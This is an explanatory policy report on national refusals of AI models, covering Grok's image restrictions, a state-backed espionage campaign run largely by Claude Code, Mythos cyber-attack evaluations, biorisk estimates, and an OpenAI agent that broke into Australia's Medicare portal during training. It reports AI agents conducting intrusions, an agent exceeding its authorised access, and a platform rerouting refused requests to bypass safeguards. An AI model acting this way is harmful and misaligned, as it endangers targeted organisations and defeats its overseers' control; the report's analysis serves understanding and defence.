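In a statement of 14 January, quoted by DW, X announced one change for all users and another only for places where the images were illegal. Some news reports conflated the two.

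| Measure in 2026 | Where it applied | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January: X limits Grok's image tools to paying subscribers | Everywhere | Free editing elsewhere on X; Grok's own app |
| 10 and 11 January: governments block Grok | Indonesia and Malaysia | All use in other countries |
| 14 January: Grok's account on X stops editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing | Everywhere | Grok's own app and website |
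| 14 January: Grok on X stops generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear | Only where such images are illegal | Other countries; Grok's own app and website |

The blocks cannot explain the limit to paying subscribers, because that limit came first. They more plausibly led to the worldwide limit on editing, since X announced it four days after Indonesia acted, and Malaysia's earlier notices had achieved very little. But X also faced pressure from larger markets. Conger and colleagues report that Britain, India and the United States had also begun investigations, and Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) described the one by Britain's media regulator on 12 January. According to TechSpot, X applied its local restriction in Britain, among other places.

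The EU's formal investigation is less likely to have caused X's restrictions. Euronews mentions the investigation first, but the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) dates it to 26 January, twelve days after X announced the restrictions. At most, X may have anticipated the investigation.

OpenAI's changes were easier to trace to Italy's refusal, because the Garante had set specific conditions and OpenAI met them one after another. Indonesia and Malaysia wanted much the same changes as X's other critics that month. Their blocks probably added to the pressure, but X might well have made the same changes without them. It is also unclear whether X promised the two governments any safeguards beyond those it had already announced.

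The safeguards were incomplete at first. The Washington Times (2026) found on 15 January that free users could still edit images on X. A week later, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's own app and website still let people generate sexual content in private. Malaysia restored access the next day.

Grok's phone apps improved. When the Tech Transparency Project tested them later, they refused to remove women's clothes. But the project also tested an app by a developer in Tokyo that used Grok to make its images, and it produced a topless picture on request. The developer said he had not known that Grok could do this, and tightened the settings.

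## Cyberattacks from abroad: Europe without Claude Mythos in 2026

An intruder can break into a bank's computers from another continent, so a government that refuses an AI model at home can do little to stop people abroad from using it against its residents. But the refusal can stop security staff at the country's own banks and hospitals from using the model to find weaknesses before an intruder does. In 2025, Chinese spies used Anthropic's Claude against organisations in several countries, and we can use their campaign to check what a refusal by one of those countries would have prevented. In 2026, the EU's banks and authorities spent months asking for Claude Mythos, which several American banks already had. Their experience gives some idea of what a country would lose by refusing a model.

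### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002 by the company. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

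The hackers chose the targets, and Claude did most of the remaining work. It mapped each target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems, and sorted the copied data by intelligence value. According to a shorter account by Anthropic, the hackers stepped in perhaps four to six times in each operation, mainly to approve the next stage. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

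Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The figure is therefore approximate, and it measures effort rather than success. Most targets seem to have kept the hackers out. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. Even so, they could attack many organisations at once with little human effort.

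### If a target's country had refused Claude

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published earlier that September, acknowledged that firms from China and other barred regions were still getting access, for instance through subsidiaries in other countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* noted that people in China could also reach Claude with a VPN. Anthropic did not disclose how GTG-1002 got its accounts, but the restriction had failed to keep the group out.

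Suppose a country with a bank among the targets had refused Claude a year earlier. Its residents would have lost the model, but the refusal would not have applied to the hackers, who were not customers there and used Claude on servers elsewhere. Only the bank's computers were inside the border, and a refusal would not stop an attack from reaching them. At most, a group that had opened its accounts through a front company in that country would have had to register another company elsewhere.

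The restriction on China applied to the attackers themselves, so it should have been a much stronger barrier than any a target's government could impose. If a state-backed group could get around it, a refusal in a country where the group didn't need an account would have made no difference.

Anthropic disrupted the campaign by closing the group's accounts over about ten days, as it identified them, and it notified affected organisations. This helped targets in every country, whether or not their governments had accepted Claude. Anthropic could do this because it controlled access to the model. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, there would have been no accounts to close. The hackers might have moved to another developer's model afterwards, since most of their other tools were ordinary open-source security-testing programs.

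### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let an outsider do something its makers never intended. Under a scheme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave about 50 partners access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software, but it did not put the model on general sale. Most partners were American, including Amazon, Apple and Google. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that the only recipient outside the United States at first was Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

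AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level exercises, each testing a particular skill. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

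AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, the increase could be partly luck. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first result, so Anthropic's lead was short.

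Both simulated networks were easier to attack than a real bank. Mythos Preview started with access to the networks, nobody was defending them, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Why defenders want the model first

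A company can use the same model abilities to find a flaw in its own software, then write and install a repair (a "patch") before anybody else knows the flaw exists. An attacker who gets an equally good model six months later can't exploit that flaw in the company's software. If the attacker gets the model first, or on the same day, the company has to repair the flaw while somebody may already be exploiting it.

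On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now slowed defenders more than finding them did. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and finding a flaw protects people only once someone has repaired it.

The head start would also be short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. An organisation that got Mythos early therefore had perhaps a year to search its systems for flaws before attackers had something similar, and getting it late left less time or none.

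### Europe asks for access

European bank supervisors noticed the problem within two weeks. On 21 April, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called for all relevant institutions to have access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) lists security and unfair competition among his reasons, because a bank that can test its defences with a better tool has an advantage over one that can't. The same day, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported that sources expected European banks to get the model within days or weeks.

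On 29 April, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, told the Reuters journalist Reinhard Becker that European banks needed Mythos to protect themselves, and urged the EU authorities to ask Anthropic or the US government for it. As ActuIA's *AI & Banks* observed in May, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, could demand repair plans and intrusion tests from banks but could not give them the model that finds security flaws.

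The Commission negotiated with Anthropic on behalf of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Reports differ on when ENISA got access to Mythos. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, puts it at the start of June. But on 1 June, the Commission confirmed only an offer, and Info.sk reported that the terms were still undecided, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) dates Anthropic's offer to late May and describes months of further argument over the type and scope of ENISA's access. ENISA therefore seems to have started its tests only around September.

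| Date in 2026 | What changed | Access in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 partners | No known bank or EU authority |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Some organisations, but not in every member state |
| June | A US order restricts foreign use of Anthropic's latest models | Anthropic withdraws access to them |
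| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5, a later version | ENISA, without the newest version, Mythos 5.1 |

The table's second and third rows draw on *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a study by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which looks for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. In it, the ESRB warns that, after this experience, EU institutions cannot count on early access to future models. The ESRB had raised its rating of cyber risk to the financial system from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). In its formal *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), it called for measures to give the EU and its member states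 adequate access.

On 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to the heads of the banks it supervises directly. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), gave them until 31 October to submit a plan for dealing with attackers who use AI. She asked them to install patches faster, watch their networks more closely and check that their technology suppliers were ready, and in the longer term to replace outdated systems. She did not mention Mythos, and described the threat as a lasting change that no single tool had caused. To free up staff, the ECB postponed one of its annual questionnaires by five months.

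Buch promised to compare the plans and share the conclusions with the banks, but she did not promise to publish them. Outsiders may therefore never learn how much of the banks' software had not been searched by a model of this kind.

The Commission also wanted a more regular way to get access. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) describes a guide that the Commission and ENISA planned to write by the end of 2026 on how AI developers can give European organisations advanced models for defence. The guide would help willing developers but would not oblige any developer to take part.

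### Defensive loss

Anthropic chose who would get Mythos, and the US government then restricted foreign access. Europe did not refuse the model, and its officials spent the spring and summer asking for it. The case is still relevant to national refusals because a bank without the model has the same gap in its defences whatever the reason. A country's defensive loss is the protection it forgoes because its own defenders lack a model, and a government that refused Mythos would have caused this loss itself.

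A refusal could do more harm than Europe's wait for Mythos did. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was withholding the model from the general public everywhere, so most criminals and most banks did not have it. If a country refuses a model that is on general sale abroad, attackers there can buy it but the country's own defenders cannot.

A government that bars the public from using a model could reduce the loss by exempting defenders such as banks, hospitals and its cybersecurity agency. The exemption would work only if the developer agreed to serve them, and that can be slow. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the ENISA talks at five months, although they covered a single agency and the Commission pressed for access throughout. A developer that had just lost its other customers in the country would have even less reason to hurry.

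### Shared software and a bank's own code

The defensive loss is smaller than it first looks, because banks around the world use the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source components. If an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in its operating system, it sends the patch to all its customers, including those in Frankfurt who have never had access to the model. Anthropic chose many of the partners it added in June because they maintain code that other organisations depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

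However, nobody else will examine the programs that a bank's own staff have written. Suppose a bank has 100 serious flaws in its systems, 70 in shared software and 30 in its own code, and Mythos can find half of each. If the makers of the shared software have the model, they repair 35 flaws and the bank benefits. If the bank itself has no access, it misses the 15 flaws it could have found in its own code. If another AI model that the bank can already use would find 9 of those 15, the bank misses only 6 flaws for lack of Mythos.

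One alternative was Claude Security, which Anthropic was selling by June and which searches code for flaws using publicly available models. It would presumably find fewer flaws than Mythos, but a country that refuses one model and keeps its rivals loses only that model's advantage over them. It would lose far more by refusing every model with strong cyber skills.

Flaws also differ in how much damage they can do. A flaw in a bank's own code exposes that bank and its customers, but one in shared software lets an attacker hit many banks at once. The ESRB is most worried about attacks through shared software, because they could disrupt payments across Europe. Preventing them depends less on whether a particular bank has Mythos than on whether the makers of its software do. Some of those makers are European companies or small open-source projects, and if they lack the model, their customers remain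 exposed.

Patches also create a risk, because an attacker can compare a program before and after a repair to find the hole, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. According to the ESRB, the latest models can cut the time this takes from weeks to hours. Banks can't install every patch immediately, because an untested one may break a critical system. The ESRB points to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which by one estimate cost the largest American companies more than $5 billion. So when Project Glasswing's partners repair thousands of flaws in shared software, they protect a European bank only if it can install the patches quickly, and otherwise put it in more danger.

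Partners also used Mythos to help write patches and check software before release. But much of a bank's delay comes from staff shortages, old systems and its own approval procedures. Most of the measures in Buch's letter, such as better backups, stricter access controls and faster patching, do not require Mythos. AISI gave similar advice after its tests. A bank that neglects these basics would still be vulnerable even with the best model available.

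### Doubts about the danger

Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank and heads Germany's banking association, said in Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026) that Mythos was something to consider in daily risk management but no reason to panic. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, wrote that it was still unclear whether Mythos was the fundamental threat Anthropic had described, since AISI could not tell whether the model would get through good defences.

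Some evidence supports these doubts. The ESRB conceded that it had little data on how such models perform in the real world, and it illustrated its study with hypothetical attacks. GTG-1002, a well-resourced group using an earlier Claude model, got into only a handful of its targets. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in people believing that its models are exceptionally powerful, though AISI's tests confirmed a large improvement on earlier models.

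If the sceptics are right, Europe's wait for Mythos was less dangerous than its supervisors feared. But AISI's reservations apply much more to attack than to defence. An attacker has to get into a network, avoid detection and work without the source code of most of its programs. A bank searching its own software has the code and no alarms to avoid. Mythos could therefore be poor at breaking into a well-run bank and still be very good at helping that bank find flaws in its software. In that case, the threat from abroad would be smaller than the headlines suggested, but a bank without Mythos would still lack a useful tool.

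### The case for a narrow release

Sewing also thought Anthropic was right to limit access for the time being, according to FStech's *Deutsche Bank chief downplays fears over Anthropic's Mythos*, even though his own bank might have wanted the model. Anthropic said in June that it did not have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model with these abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. GTG-1002 had already shown that an ordinary sales restriction would not keep determined attackers out. Each new recipient also gives someone another chance to steal or leak access, so releasing the model to every bank in Europe would have carried some risk for those banks.

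A narrow release is a sensible way to gain time, but it protects people only if the right organisations get the model. Nagel also wanted to prevent misuse, but he objected to limiting access to a select club of large American corporations. Anthropic could have kept the group just as small and included more foreign makers of widely used software. Including one of them would probably have protected more Europeans than including a single European bank, because the software maker's repairs would have reached all its customers.

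A small group could not meet the need for long. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had a place in Project Glasswing at the time. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify. It included Mythos 5.1, which ENISA had been unable to get a month earlier. A country that had refused Mythos would have shut its security teams out of that programme unless it had exempted them.

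## An engineered pandemic: how much risk one country's refusal removes

Suppose someone abroad uses an AI model to help make a dangerous virus and releases it. Within weeks, travellers carry the virus into a country whose government refused the model a year earlier. No such attack has come to light. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also found no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or releasing a pathogen on its own. A short calculation can estimate how much the refusal lowers the risk to residents, but the refusal can lower that risk only if AI models help people make pathogens.

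### A laboratory trial with beginners

The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless. In one group, 76 people could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

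Three of the five tasks were core to the work: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore rules out a very large benefit from those models, but a moderate benefit remains possible.

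Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the steps of most tasks. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could also have hindered people. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

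Bad advice may explain part of this weak result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. It looked at a step in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before any manual work began. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted, so poor manual skill was probably a smaller obstacle than it had appeared in the trial.

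Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A new trial might well find a larger benefit, but nobody seems to have published a comparable one with 2026 models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard anyway, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the people without a model learned to grow cells. But hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence, and Active Site had supplied the laboratory and materials.

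### What developers report about newer models

AI models improve people's results much more in computer-based tests than in laboratory tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which participants without a model earned 27% of the available marks on average, and those with Mythos Preview earned up to 68%.

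Developers publish their own assessments in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few experts whose knowledge a team would need to develop a new weapon.

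Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats the model as having crossed CB-1, as a precaution, because the company finds it hard to be sure whether it has. On a test of practical virology questions, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Biologists who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with it typically rated its help 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. But it guessed at doses and yields and overstated what a design could achieve. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, so a beginner would benefit less than the test score suggests.

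Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, and that its safeguards kept the risk of catastrophe from known weapons "low, but still not negligible". It had been less sure in June about an earlier model, Mythos 5. It called that CB-2 decision a much less clear judgment than before, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The newest assessment, a November exercise with Mythos 5.2, had similar results. Of 16 people working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to say what result would have changed its mind.

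These are a company's judgments about its own products. In its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run larger trials with people and to arrange independent risk assessments. Some biologists are less worried than Anthropic. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk fairly limited, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting. He thinks this could change as developers improve models built for biology.

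On this evidence, current models probably give beginners modest help in the laboratory and trained people more help, mainly with planning and analysis. That is enough reason to take the hypothetical attack seriously.

### Calculating what a refusal prevents

A refusal prevents harm if it applies to the people who would cause it, if they then stop using the model, and if they don't do the same damage with another one. We can multiply these conditions together:

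Protected share = reach × (1 − evasion) × (1 − substitution)

Net protection = protected share × expected harm − defensive loss

Reach is the share of the expected harm that comes from activity the refusal covers. A national refusal covers only use inside the country, so reach is close to 100% for a harm that only local use can cause, and close to zero if nearly everyone who might cause the harm lives elsewhere. Evasion and substitution, both seen in the blocks of ChatGPT and Grok, reduce the protection further.

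Expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. It should include only harm that would not happen without AI, since some attackers would succeed anyway. If a model made success 1.42 times as likely, about 30% of the successes by people using it would be due to the model. Defensive loss must be measured in the same unit as the harm, such as deaths per year.

The following table compares a faulty consumer product, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, with an engineered pandemic. All inputs are illustrative.

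| | Faulty consumer product | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Evasion | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Substitution | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Calculation | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 |
| Protected share | 53% | 0.1% |

Suppose the faulty chatbot would injure 100 residents, 95 of them through use inside the country. The refusal keeps four-fifths of those 95, or 76 people, off the chatbot. About 23 of the 76 turn to another chatbot and are injured in the same way, so the refusal prevents about 53 injuries.

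The pandemic column assumes a country with 1% of the world's would-be attackers. If attackers were spread evenly over the world's population, that country would have about as many people as Germany. Of every 1,000 attackers worldwide, 10 live there. Eight of them get around the refusal and one switches to a different model, so the refusal stops one of the 1,000.

The assumption of high evasion reflects how determined such people are likely to be. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biology research that could have supported weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes one of them, a grant application for work on making a virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic linked it to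 a military research institute, although the application presented the researchers as civilians.

The applicants reached Claude through an intermediary platform that bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the platform automatically sent it to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic closed the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network, but the operator came back with new identities.

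Such research also has legitimate uses, such as developing vaccines, and Business Standard's account doesn't establish that anyone in the five cases wanted a weapon. Five cases are also too few to estimate what share of attackers would evade a refusal. The figure of 0.8 may be too low for a state laboratory and too high for a loner with no money or contacts.

Substitution is just as uncertain. Three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the two models differed only modestly in biology. A government that refused only Mythos 5.1 would have left a close equivalent on sale, although Anthropic put stricter biology safeguards on Opus 5.5. An attacker may find it harder to get an equally good model without safeguards, so 0.5 could be too high at present.

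### Why reach matters most

Suppose the country faces a 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic, made with AI's help, that would kill 100,000 of its residents. That is 100 expected deaths a year. Before counting any defensive loss, the refusal averts 0.1% of these, or 0.1 expected deaths a year.

Better enforcement would not change this much:

| Change to the pandemic example | Protected share | Expected deaths averted per year |
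|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Nobody switches to another model | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Nobody evades the refusal | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| No switching and no evasion | 1% | 1 |
| Reach rises to 10% | 1% | 1 |
| Reach rises to 100% | 10% | 10 |

The protected share is the product of three terms, so doubling any one of them doubles it. Reach matters most here because only 1% of attackers live in the country. Perfect enforcement could raise the protected share fivefold and an end to substitution could double it, but neither can raise it above that 1%. For the faulty chatbot, reach is already 95%, so a regulator who wants to prevent more injuries should work on evasion and substitution.

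A government can do little to extend the reach of its own refusal. Even heavy spending on blocking VPNs and checking identities would not affect the 99% of attackers outside that reach. Only other governments can bring those attackers under a refusal, either by joining it or because one of them is the host state.

A refusal's reach is so low because a virus that spreads easily between people can arrive from anywhere, which exposes the country to attackers all over the world. If an attacker used a poison instead, most of the victims would be near him. A country's own residents might then pose much of the danger to it, and a refusal would have a larger reach.

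Would-be attackers are not spread evenly either, and some are far more dangerous than others. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who believes that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons. If he is right, state programmes may account for much of the danger, because they have trained staff and proper laboratories. A refusal in Germany would not apply to any of them, so its reach could be well below 1%. Reach could be higher in a country with an unusually capable group of extremists, but they might also be the best at evading the refusal.

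### A small share of an enormous harm

A supporter of the refusal could answer that even a tiny share of an enormous harm is worth preventing. The pandemic might be far worse than the example assumes. With a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths at home, the country would face 10,000 expected deaths a year, and the same refusal would avert ten of them. Most governments would gladly save ten lives a year if they had to give up little to do it.

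Refusing a useful AI model is expensive, though. Suppose the government is willing to spend €5 million to prevent one death. The refusal's protection against a pandemic is then worth €500,000 a year in the first example and €50 million in the second, or less than one cent and about 60 cents per resident in a country of 80 million. If the average resident would pay more than that each year to keep the model, the refusal costs more than this protection is worth. The government may still have good reasons to refuse the model because of local harms, but the pandemic risk adds very little to them.

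The defensive loss also grows with the size of the pandemic. If doctors and vaccine researchers would respond to an outbreak even 0.1% less effectively without the model, the refusal would lead to about as many deaths as it prevented, however many people the pandemic might kill.

As with cyber defence, an exemption for researchers could limit this loss, and Anthropic already makes a similar distinction between researchers and the public. The public version of the model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, while life-science organisations can apply for access to Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These safeguards apply to users in every country, so they reach much further than a national refusal. They can fail, but they give a government less reason to withhold the public version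 from its residents.

The government could also use the same money and staff for something else. Britain is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is supposed to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and stop people using AI to build biological weapons. Nobody knows how far it will reduce the danger. But if a programme of this kind cut deaths from an engineered pandemic by 1%, it would save ten times as many lives in the country as the refusal.

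A larger pandemic would not change that ratio, because it would multiply the benefits of both measures by the same factor. Someone who thinks the danger is enormous should therefore care more about choosing the better measure. A government can pursue both, but the benefits of refusing the model would still have to outweigh what the country loses by refusing it.

Checking orders of synthetic DNA is another option. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on such orders. A supplier that refuses to make a dangerous sequence stops a customer whichever AI model he used, if any. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could sometimes, though not reliably, design DNA that passed some screening tests, and an attacker may find a supplier in a country without such rules.

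### Stopping the pathogen instead of the model

Once a pathogen is spreading, a country can try to keep it out, detect it early and protect people against it. These measures work even if the country does not know where the attacker lived or which model he used. The COVID-19 pandemic showed that some of them can work well.

Closing borders mostly delayed the spread of COVID-19. Chinazzi and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak*, modelled the travel ban on Wuhan, the Chinese city with the first known outbreak. They estimated that the ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days. It reduced cases carried to other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February, but many infected travellers had already left. Even a lasting 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China would have had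 little effect unless countries also sharply reduced transmission at home.

Some island states did much better. New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners on 19 March 2020, while it still had few cases, then combined quarantine for returning residents with a strict lockdown. By the end of 2021, about 50 people there had died of COVID-19. Britain, which has about 13 times as many people, had recorded around 150,000 deaths.

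Geography alone does not explain the difference, since Britain is an island state too. Its borders stayed largely open in early 2020, and *Establishment and lineage dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in the UK* (du Plessis et al., 2021) traces Britain's first wave to more than 1,000 separate introductions. New Zealand also had a lockdown and a smaller, more remote population, so the border closure explains only part of its success. The closure also left thousands of citizens struggling to get home.

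A border closure depends on early detection. If infections double every three days, a country that acts a week sooner starts with about one-fifth as many cases. AI may help with detection. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a *Wired* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

The time New Zealand gained was so valuable because vaccines arrived before the virus spread widely there. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 19.8 million of the 31.4 million deaths that would otherwise have occurred worldwide in their first year, a 63% reduction. That is the effect of a whole vaccination campaign. A government that spends a little more on preparation would gain only a fraction of it, but even a small fraction could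 be much larger than 0.1%.

An engineered pathogen could be harder to stop. An attacker might release it in several countries at once, including the one that plans to close its border, or design it to escape the immunity people already have. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from a published genetic sequence to approval, and a faster-spreading or deadlier disease could kill many people in that time. A closed border would do little against a release inside the country, and residents would depend on how quickly doctors noticed the first cases and how soon a vaccine was ready.

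## Loss of control: the OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

An AI agent can break into a computer system even if nobody wants it to. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an agent that OpenAI was training and testing was looking up statistics when it entered closed parts of a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. This was a mild case of loss of control, which means that an AI system acts outside what its operators intended or authorised. In the extreme case, its operators would also be unable to stop it.

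### From the breach to the Prime Minister's office

OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company gives its models many such questions to train them to find and interpret public information.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. The dates below come from Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, which summarised almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament on 23 November.

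| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing past training and tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, using an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
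| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public a few days later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. According to Information Age, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

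### What the agent reached

The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote some files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen any patient's records. A statement of 28 September mentioned the credentials, which contradicted OpenAI's first email reporting no evidence that the model had accessed any credentials.

Services Australia rated the impact "low" on 15 September. Three days later, a briefing for the responsible minister repeated the rating and said there was no evidence of access to credentials. Officials had based the rating on an account that OpenAI later changed. The rating may still be right, since the portal held statistics for researchers and Albanese still described the direct consequences as minor in November.

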